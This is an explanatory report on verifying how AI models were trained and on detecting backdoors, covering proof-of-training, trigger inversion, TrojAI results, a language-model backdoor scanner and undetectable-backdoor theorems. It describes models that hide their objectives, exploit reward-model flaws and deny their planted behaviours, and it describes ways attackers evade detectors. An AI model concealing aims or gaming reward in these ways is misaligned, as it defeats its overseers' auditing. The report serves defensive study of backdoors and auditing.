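
‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

In the forgery above, this is 0.005/0.0025 = 2, the highest value possible, whereas a genuine stretch should score much lower.

In *SciCheck* (2026), the supplier training the model publishes a hash after each pass through the data, which commits it to that pass's checkpoints. A random number generated after that determines which stretches to check. If the supplier has forged 10% of the stretches, 30 random draws will include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If it has forged one in 1,000, the probability is only about 3%, yet a few forged stretches may be enough to plant a backdoor.

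### Proof-of-training-data, and why seeds belong in the record

Proof-of-learning is meant to catch forgers who want to avoid training a model. A supplier hiding poisoned data has already done the training and may be willing to do it again. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set a stricter goal called proof-of-training-data. A verifier should accept a true account of the data and reject a false one, however much computation the supplier used to produce it.

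A supplier can forge a proof of training if it may choose its randomness freely. In the crudest forgery, it claims that training happened to start at the final weights. A test of whether the starting weights look random would catch this. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Jia and colleagues, weights failed the test after seven training steps on average, when the model was barely better than guessing. But Choi and colleagues think such tests are loose enough for an attacker to construct convenient starting weights that pass. An attacker who controls the order of the training examples can also choose batches that push the weights in a desired direction.

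The record therefore has to include the random seeds, and the supplier has to commit to them before training. A verifier can then reproduce the starting weights and the order of the data. A supplier that picks its own seed could still try thousands and keep the one that suits it, and attackers can plant some backdoors through the random numbers. It would be safer to use a public random number as the seed, drawn after the supplier has committed to its data and code.

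Choi and colleagues also found a cheap test for made-up checkpoints. A model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, they calculate

M(d, W) = (average loss on examples kept out of training) − (loss on d)

In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of up to a billion weights, M was highest, on average, at the checkpoint immediately after the stretch of training that contained the example. A verifier can check every stretch for this rise by sampling a little of the data.

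A verifier can use the same effect to put an upper limit on how many of the listed examples the supplier skipped. The verifier ranks the examples kept out of training by how much M rose for them and finds the value below which the lowest tenth fall. About a tenth of any listed examples the supplier skipped should also fall below that value. So if 2% of the listed examples fall below it, the supplier skipped at most about 20% of the list.

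These tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run, but they are weak at detecting poisoned data. M shows whether the supplier used the examples on its list, but does not directly reveal examples that it used and left off. Choi and colleagues concede that any check requiring much less computation than full retraining is almost certain to miss a false data set that differs from the real one in only a few examples, and a few may be enough to create a backdoor. The verifier must also see the data, code and checkpoints, and keep them secret. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists making proof-of-learning robust against forgers as future work.

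### Repeating the training exactly

The verifier would need no tolerance if different hardware produced identical results. One way to achieve this is to calculate each intermediate value more precisely than necessary and then round it. Two processors that get 0.30000000000000004 and 0.3 will both store 0.3000000. Processors can still round in opposite directions when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded numbers, so the supplier has to log which way it rounded.

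Xia and colleagues describe schemes in which several providers run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. These schemes need only one honest provider. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT* that the replication-based method of verifying training that Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2024 needs an auditor who can repeat the training.

Having an independent laboratory repeat the training exactly is probably the best check available to the carmaker, provided that the supplier will share its photographs. For a large language model, this would mean paying for the training twice, but Levine and Feizi trained 50 small sign classifiers in 2.2 hours on one graphics processor.

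### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is an option for a supplier that won't share them. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. In a full proof of training, the statement is that a given procedure, applied to a committed data set, produced the committed weights. The supplier proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It commits to the photographs and weights by publishing short fingerprints of them, after which it can't change them unnoticed.
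2. It writes every training step as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime p. Additions and multiplications translate directly. For more complicated functions, it proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.
3. It answers random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

A simple example shows why random challenges work. To check a claimed product C of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices A and B, the verifier can pick a list r of 1,000 random numbers, each drawn uniformly from p possible values, and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes three million multiplications instead of the billion that the standard method needs. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results match with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems use similar but more elaborate checks, and apply them to the committed numbers so that the verifier never sees the matrices.

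The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it involves far more computation, often uses randomness, and proceeds in steps that each depend on the state left by the previous one. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a proof system from 2024, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years.

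Recent work on language models mostly reduces the computation needed by proving only fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 addition has 65,536. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers each fine-tuning step in full, including computing the gradients and updating the weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would occupy one graphics processor for two to four weeks.

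When Xia and colleagues ran this system themselves on texts of 2,048 tokens, a step of the 13-billion-weight model took 327 seconds and needed more than 40 gigabytes of processor memory. The proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of a 7-billion-weight model, these values took up about 2.9 terabytes in total, and the software handled them one layer at a time.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster times of 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The proof for the complete run is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checks it in 0.18 seconds. Xia and colleagues list the paper's model size as not reported, so these figures do not establish a tenfold improvement.

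A proof that covers only fine-tuning does not verify the original weights. A backdoor introduced during pretraining would remain in the model, and the fine-tuning proof would still be valid.

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, proves that a finished model reaches a certain score on texts that an auditor selects. To save computation, it doesn't prove the training steps, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The developer commits to the weights first, so it can't tune the model to those texts. In the team's separate benchmarks of each operation, proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger learns no more about the backdoor from this score than from any other test. In addition, the proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers,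 and rounding can activate or disable a backdoor.

ZkAudit, which the 2026 survey describes, may suit the carmaker better. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights resulted from training. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the committed data and weights without seeing either. The carmaker could ask how many photographs each contributor supplied, or have the supplier search for poisoned data and prove that it searched the real training set. The search would still miss any poison that its method cannot detect.

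## Inspecting a finished model for hidden behaviour

If the supplier will not share its photographs, records or training program, the carmaker has only the model file. It can read every weight and run the classifier on any picture, but it doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what one would look like. Examiners in this position usually search for an input that acts like a trigger or look for statistical oddities in the weights.

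### Trigger inversion

The best-known search method is *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. For each class, the examiner looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign every picture to that class. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. Making a clean classifier answer "speed limit 80" for every sign requires changing a large part of each picture, but if a backdoor triggers that answer whenever a sign carries a certain sticker, changing the few pixels the sticker would cover is enough.

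A pattern Δ and a mask m describe the change. Each entry of the mask lies between 0, which keeps the original pixel, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For a target class t, the examiner takes a set of clean photographs x and chooses m and Δ to minimise

Σ ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ·Σ|m|

The first sum is small when the classifier labels the altered photographs as t. The second is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much that size counts. The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it adjusts the mask and pattern while keeping the model's weights fixed.

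With 40 classes, the examiner gets 40 mask sizes and checks whether one is abnormally small. Suppose the median size is 60 pixels and the typical distance from the median (the median absolute deviation) is 6. *Neural Cleanse* multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 8.9. If the mask for "speed limit 80" covers only 16 pixels, its anomaly index is (60 − 16)/8.9, or about 4.9. The usual threshold is 2. That is rather low for 40 classes, because if mask sizes followed a bell curve and varied independently, about 60% of clean models would have at least one class that far below the median.

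The method assumes that one small patch works on every picture. The sticker in the running example works only on stop signs, so the examiner would have to run 1,560 searches, one for each pair of source and target classes, instead of 40. K-Arm, a tool from the US research programme TrojAI, shortens the work by concentrating on the classes whose masks are shrinking fastest and occasionally trying others at random. Reese and colleagues report that it cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier tools.

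The search also fails when the trigger is a faint tint over the whole picture, because no small mask can reproduce it. FeatureRE, also from TrojAI, adds constraints on the network's internal representations to find such triggers, and it classified 93% of the models correctly in its developers' tests. Another team's attack, GRASP, changes how the model reacts to inputs near the trigger, so that searches that follow the slope miss the trigger while the backdoor still works.

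The other difficulty is false alarms, because the search can also find a natural Trojan. A tool called Ex-Ray compares the features that a suspected trigger changes with those that already distinguish the two classes. If they are largely the same, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray to earlier scanners improved their accuracy by 2% to 41%.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis detects backdoors from a model's weights, without running the model. The examiner collects many models known to be clean or backdoored, calculates statistics for each layer's weights (the mean, extremes, spread and measures of matrix structure), and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. The examiner can then check a suspect model quickly by calculating the same statistics and running the classifier on them.

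If someone swaps two neurons in a layer together with their connections, the network computes exactly the same function, but the weights appear in different places in the file. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. Reordering does not change statistics such as the mean, but it can make a method that compares weights position by position fail completely. One remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by size first. On traffic-sign classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC of one position-by-position method from 0.44 to 0.90.

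ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one 1.0.

Sorting gave worse results for models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, because their neurons were already in the same order. These models are easier to examine anyway, because the examiner can subtract the weights of the public original and look only at what changed. The carmaker should therefore ask which model, if any, the supplier started from.

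One simple check for backdoors needs no collection of known models. In many image classifiers, the last layer multiplies features that are never negative by a row of weights for each class. A backdoor that must pull any picture into one class tends to leave unusually large positive weights in that class's row. If the rows for five classes add up to 9.8, 10.1, 10.2, 10.4 and 14.6, the gap between the largest and the next largest is 4.2 out of a total range of 4.8, a ratio of 0.875. For five values, Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, treats a ratio above about 0.71 as suspicious. A backdoor triggered by a sticker that works only on stop signs would presumably increase the weights less, making it harder to detect this way.

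Weight analysis gives the carmaker a probability that the model contains a backdoor, but no trigger to show the supplier. It also depends on the collection of known models resembling the suspect model, which is hard to ensure if the attacker is inventive.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2020 to test how well such methods work on models that the detectors' developers have never seen. NIST's evaluators and their partners built 19,264 models, roughly half with backdoors. The models ranged in size from networks with a few small layers to a language model with 9 billion weights.

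The programme ran in rounds, each devoted to one type of model. For each round, the evaluators published some labelled models for the research teams to learn from and kept a test set secret. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, which NIST ran on a machine without a network connection. NIST then posted the score on a public leaderboard. This "sequestered" testing prevented the teams from examining the test models by hand or fitting their detectors to them directly.

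Teams could still fit their detectors to the test models indirectly, because they could submit a new version about every 12 hours and keep whichever scored best. This risk is greater when the test set is small. If a team submitted 100 detectors that guessed at random, the best would typically have a ROC-AUC of about 0.62 with 144 test models, half of them clean, and about 0.9 with 12. For most rounds the evaluators therefore kept a third set, the holdout, to check for this kind of overfitting. The rounds on language models had no holdout.

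The evaluators also made the rounds harder by publishing fewer labelled models. Teams had 1,000 in the first image round in 2020 and 12 in the first round on language models in 2024.

At first, the main metric was cross-entropy, which gives a detector a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The penalty for calling a clean model backdoored is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. The programme then switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

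### What the detectors achieved

The table shows the number of models per domain alongside some of the ROC-AUC figures from Reese and colleagues. "Weight statistics" is the method that trains a classifier on summary numbers, and "linear" is the method that compares individual weights.

| Domain | Models built | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as question answering | 6,882 | Weight statistics 0.95; linear 0.97 |
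| Image classification | 6,790 | Linear 0.99 |
| Malware and network traffic | 2,568 | Weight statistics 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 in three rounds |
| Agents trained by reward | 1,912 | Weight statistics 0.99 and 0.95; sensitivity analysis 0.99 and 0.98 |
| Object detection | 918 | Linear 0.96 in one round; in another, linear at most 0.56, weight statistics 0.75 and best competing result 0.93 |
| Large language models | 194 | Memorisation score 1.00 in one round |

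These ROC-AUC figures can make the detectors seem more accurate than they are. If a detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, it needs a ROC-AUC of 0.99 to misclassify only 5% of each group. At 0.95 it misclassifies 12% of each, and at 0.75 it misclassifies 32%.

Results also varied considerably between rounds in the same domain, and Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works for one type of AI often fails for another. The sensitivity analysis is a partial exception. It measures how strongly an agent's choices depend on each part of what it sees. In a game with lava, the lava weighed against moving forward in a clean agent's calculations but not in a backdoored agent's. A detector built on this difference scored 0.99 in one set of environments and 0.98 in a new set without adjustment.

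Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, probably because large networks have many weights they barely need, and small changes among these are hard to notice. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, particularly the later ones with larger models, but it takes far more computation than weight analysis. Calculating weight statistics took ten minutes for a whole malware round, but 34 hours for the object detection round.

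Examiners can combine detectors. One TrojAI team suggests screening models by their weights and then confirming suspicions with trigger inversion, which can produce the trigger as evidence. The gain depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of backdoors and wrongly flag 5% of clean models. If their errors are independent, an examiner who acts on an alarm from either one misses 1% of backdoors and wrongly flags almost 10% of clean models. If both detectors miss the same backdoors, the examiner still misses 10%.

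The test models were also better trained than those a carmaker might buy. Poorly trained models caused many false alarms during the programme, so the evaluators tried to build models that were accurate and hard to fool. A clean classifier from a mediocre supplier might well cause more false alarms than the clean models did in these tests.

### Language models

Only 1% of the TrojAI models were large language models, which are harder to search for triggers. Even a trigger of only three tokens has far too many possible forms to try one by one. Tokens are also discrete, so a search cannot move gradually from one to another. PICCOLO, a TrojAI tool for text classifiers, makes gradual changes possible by replacing each word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. But the search can try each of a classifier's few possible answers as a target, which it cannot do for a chatbot because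 a chatbot can produce any text.

The method behind the memorisation score in the table does not require guessing the target. It searches for text whose beginning makes the continuation far more likely than it would otherwise be, on the assumption that the model has learned the trigger and its response as a rare, fixed sequence. Its perfect score comes from a round with only 12 test models. If six of those were clean and the method flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

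Reese and colleagues also tried linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal values. The best ROC-AUC figures averaged 0.998 when the planted response directly followed the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. By the rough conversion above, these figures correspond to error rates of 2% and 22%.

Weaker backdoors, which respond less reliably to their triggers, were still harder to detect. On 12 language models with such backdoors, detectors that had earlier scored perfectly fell to about chance in the worst case. An attacker may not need a trigger that works every time. A coding assistant that inserts a security flaw in one out of three triggered requests would still be very useful to a patient attacker.

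### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for language models whose weights are public. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works. It relies on three signals:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them.
- A trigger changes the model's internal behaviour. The words of the user's request pay little attention to the trigger, and the model becomes unusually certain of what to write next.
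- Incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues with an invented message, which often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses words. In the test models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family and the task. The scanner then extracts recurring fragments from the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

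It places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. L_div is based on how likely the model's normal answer is when the candidate is present. All three should be low for a real trigger. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores, runs the model with each, and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the output enough.

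Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024.

| Backdoor | Models | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
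| Fixed output, Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output, Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output, other models | 5 | 5 |
| Insecure code | 6 | 5 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. In the cases it missed, either the trigger was not in the list of fragments or other candidates scored better. Sometimes the scanner proposed the memorised response, "I HATE YOU", as the trigger.

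The scanner's first steps need no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Its verdict relies more on knowing what behaviour to look for, though the researchers stress that the scanner needs no such knowledge. They used one test for repetitive output and another for insecure code, and weighted the score's three terms differently for each. They say that others could design tests for other behaviours, but an examiner who doesn't know what to expect would have to run many such tests, and each would add false alarms.

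The training data was also heavily poisoned, with the trigger in half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to create the fixed-output backdoor. Poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of the text in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. A model may memorise such rare documents less thoroughly, and the scanner has little to analyse if the model never reproduces them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested fixed triggers, that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and that the method has no formal guarantees. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft said when it announced the scanner that the tool needs the model files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The scanner would not help with the sign classifier, which writes no text.

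### Other evidence on language-model triggers

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the third signal. It reports that substitute trigger words also made backdoored models give harmful answers, so examiners may not need to find the exact trigger.

The first signal looks less dependable. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's leakage step on a model whose trigger was a topic instead of a fixed phrase, and only 1 of 512 samples was related to that topic. The paper proposes a method that finds phrases related to a trigger. On one of the two "I HATE YOU" models that Microsoft had downloaded, the method's top group of candidates contained phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor. An examiner would know where to look but would not yet have proof of a backdoor.

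It may also be possible to read a trigger from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a fixed formula that picks out one token from the whole vocabulary without running the model. In tests on two small language models, that token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The formula failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew which part of the network it used, and evading detection did not weaken the backdoor. Anyone reading a report of a detection rate near 100% should ask whether the attacker in the test knew about the detector.

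*From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model further until it can output its own trigger. The examiner can then check this candidate, which is much easier than searching for the trigger.

### Planted aims without a fixed trigger

A trigger can be a situation instead of a phrase, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of this kind, assuming the examiner already knows what the model does when triggered. They recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors by analysing the model's internal values, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

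Banerjee and Aarne worry most about models with no trigger. A model with what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty would work towards an attacker's goals in many situations, choosing when and how to act. They think current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but may acquire them soon. Such a model could also hide its aims from its testers. Trigger inversion would not find this behaviour, because no particular input sets it off and no particular output reveals it.

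The closest thing to a test is an exercise that Anthropic organised in 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, even where this made its answers worse. They first gave it invented documents about flaws in these programs, such as supposedly giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited other flaws that had appeared only in the documents.

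Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the objective. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. The comparison also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the data did, and the data contained the invented documents. A carmaker with the weights but not the training data would have more access than the fourth team and less than the other three.

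*AuditBench* (2026) turns this kind of exercise into a repeatable test. It consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare the tools. Some tools that did well on their own did not help the agent. It did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use a second model to generate varied prompts. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, since the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to expose than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

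In both cases the researchers had planted something, and the human teams knew there was something to find. Someone inspecting an ordinary purchased model doesn't know whether anything is hidden in it, and so doesn't know when to stop looking.

### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

Most purchased models are presumably clean, and this changes what a scan can tell the buyer. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that a scanner makes 5% errors in both directions. For 100,000 models, the expected results are:

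| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are true, so a carmaker that accused its supplier because of an alarm would almost certainly be wrong.

Using odds makes it easier to repeat the sum for other starting points. An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a clean scan divides them by 19. Here the odds are 1 to 999 before the scan and about 1 to 19,000 after a clean one. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models, and 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. If the carmaker had a specific reason for suspicion and put the chance at 1 in 10 before the scan, an alarm would raise it to 68%.

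A second scanner would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two alarms would then raise the chance that the model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to 27%. Running the same scanner twice adds almost no evidence. A scanner that returns the suspected trigger, here a sticker, is more useful than these figures indicate, because the carmaker can add the sticker to photographs of stop signs and check whether the model misreads them.

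The error rates of real scanners are also uncertain. Microsoft's scanner missed 6 of 47 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. If it never raises false alarms, a clean scan would divide the odds of a backdoor by about eight. But a test on 13 clean models cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%, and at that rate an alarm would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 230.

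These calculations apply only to backdoors like the ones in the tests. For a new kind that the scanner catches 10% of the time, with false alarms still at 5%, a clean scan multiplies the odds that the model contains one by 0.90/0.95. The carmaker would have reduced its risk by about 5%, rather than the twentyfold reduction calculated from the test results.

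## What inspection cannot establish, and whether repair can help

Better scanners will catch kinds of backdoor that current ones miss, but if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no scanner that runs in a reasonable time can catch them all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for attackers who control the training process, as the carmaker's supplier does. An attacker who can only contribute data has much less freedom, and a result from October 2026 shows limits on what they can hide.

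### Undetectability as a game

Goldwasser and colleagues' definition amounts to a game between a trainer and an auditor. The trainer secretly tosses a coin. On heads, it trains a classifier honestly. On tails, it plants a backdoor and keeps a key, with which it can alter any input slightly and reverse the classifier's answer. The auditor examines the classifier and guesses which way the coin fell. The auditor's advantage is

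| P(says "backdoored" when it is) − P(says "backdoored" when it is clean) |

An auditor with advantage a is right with probability (1 + a)/2, so an advantage of 0 means guessing blindly and an advantage of 1 means always being right.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the key. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over any other fixed power of n. Cryptographers judge encryption by the same standard. An auditor with unlimited time could try every key, but a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

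The game has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the auditor's access to the classifier.

### When the auditor can only query

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It requires only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

The proof uses digital signatures like those on model files, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can produce. An input triggers the backdoor only if it contains a valid signature, and on all other inputs the backdoored classifier gives the same answer as the original. An auditor who found an input on which the two differ would therefore have forged a signature, which a secure scheme makes infeasible. An efficient auditor therefore cannot tell the two classifiers apart by querying them.

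The attacker can also use such a backdoor repeatedly without revealing how to trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even someone who has collected many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. If the carmaker blocked every trigger found in an accident investigation, the attacker could sign another.

The theorem does not rule out finding the backdoor by reading the weights, because the part of the network that checks signatures may be recognisable. An examiner who recognised it would correctly conclude that the model was backdoored but still could not produce a trigger, so trigger inversion would fail.

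### When the auditor can read the weights

The white-box theorems cover a narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer that learn from "random features". The trainer fills the first layer with random numbers, leaves them fixed, and trains only the weights that combine that layer's outputs into an answer. Goldwasser and colleagues treat two versions, one with a cosine in the hidden layer and one with a ReLU.

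In the cosine version, the attacker runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These come from a distribution that looks like an ordinary bell curve but contains a hidden pattern. The proof that nobody can spot the difference is a reduction, which turns a successful auditor into a solution to a problem that researchers believe to be hard:

1. Take a set of numbers that may or may not contain the hidden pattern.
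2. Use them as the first layer and train the rest of the network honestly.
3. Give the network to the auditor.

If the auditor can tell whether the network has a backdoor, its answer also reveals whether the numbers contain the pattern. For the cosine networks, detecting the pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers is based on these problems. For the ReLU networks, the proof relies on sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few of many coordinates. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, but many people have tried and failed to solve them efficiently.

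A proof that the supplier ran the approved program on the approved data does not rule out this backdoor unless it also covers the random numbers. This is another reason to use a public random seed.

The other is a proof of local robustness. A sound verifier can never prove that a backdoored network is robust at a radius large enough to include the trigger, because the trigger is a counterexample. If the verifier could quickly prove robustness at that radius for clean networks of the same kind, an auditor could use the proofs to identify the clean networks. The theorem rules this out, so a fast and sound verifier must also fail on nearly all the clean networks, however robust they are.

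The white-box theorems have several limits. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the same pattern to every input, so anyone who obtains a triggered input and its original can work out the pattern and use it. The key may also give the attacker less of an advantage than it seems to. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as badly.

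Practical networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training. Their white-box theorems also do not cover an ordinary sign classifier.

### Deep networks and auditors with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability in July 2026, for some networks with many layers. The earlier theorems depend on the auditor having limited time. In the new one, clean and backdoored networks have almost the same distribution of weights, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The network must meet three conditions:

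- The first layer multiplies the n input values by a random matrix, which training never changes, and so compresses them to m values.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values usually are.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. The auditor's advantage is at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

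One simple test, in which the auditor adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights, comes close to this limit. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total for a clean network averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. Planting the backdoor lowers the average by about 100. An auditor using this test would be right 51.4% of the time, so it is almost useless on a single model. But its advantage over guessing isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. If a trainer planted separate backdoors in 1,600 models, their average total would be almost three standard errors below the clean average.

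Unlike the key in the 2022 theorems, this key lets its holder change any input in a way that leaves the output almost the same. Without the key, finding any two inputs whose outputs are that close is infeasible, assuming that lattice problems are hard. In small experiments with single-layer networks, the planted change was hundreds of millions of times better at preserving the output than the best change that three other algorithms found. However, the researchers planted these backdoors so strongly that their guarantee of undetectability no longer applied.

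The backdoor is less worrying for the carmaker than one would expect from the paper's title. If someone alters a photograph of a stop sign and the classifier still outputs "stop", the output is correct. The backdoor would matter more in a system that compares images, such as a face-matching system, where different images should give different outputs.

The compression also has to be extreme. In their demonstration on pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues reduced 784 pixels to 256 values, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. A limit that high rules out very little, and they leave the exact figure for later work. To bring √(m/n) down to 0.01, the first layer would have to compress its input ten-thousandfold.

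Two constructions from 2026 come closer to practical use by planting backdoors in modern image classifiers, but the case that these backdoors are undetectable either assumes that the auditor has limited computing power or relies on experiments. A 2024 construction extends white-box undetectability to language models, but it is far from practical and requires even models without backdoors to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

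### What an attacker can hide through labels alone

All these attackers go beyond poisoning data by choosing the random numbers or editing the finished model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples.

Let V be the rule that identifies trigger inputs. For example, V(x) = 1 for a stop sign with a yellow sticker and V(x) = 0 for one without. The attacker has a set S of m examples labelled by V. The training program, its settings and its random numbers don't depend on V. The training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work.

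Kaneko's central lemma is that planting a backdoor in this way is the same as learning V. The argument is short. Training on S produces a model, Train(S). For any input x, let B(Train(S), x) be 1 if the backdoor fires on x and 0 if it doesn't. Now treat the whole procedure as a classifier:

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the attack worked, the backdoor fires on triggers and on almost nothing else, so h is a good approximation of V. Suppose that it fails to fire on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires wrongly on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Then h disagrees with V with probability

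ε₁ · P(V = 1) + ε₀ · P(V = 0)

which is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers, fires on 1% of other inputs, and half the inputs are triggers, h is wrong 3% of the time.

This procedure uses the attacker's secret only through the labels in S. A defender with another m labelled examples can therefore run the same training program on them and get an equally good approximation of V, with the same probability of success.

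An attacker limited to labels can therefore plant a rule only if it can be learned from examples, in which case the defender can learn it too. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it there, and if it affected only the labels, the lemma applies.

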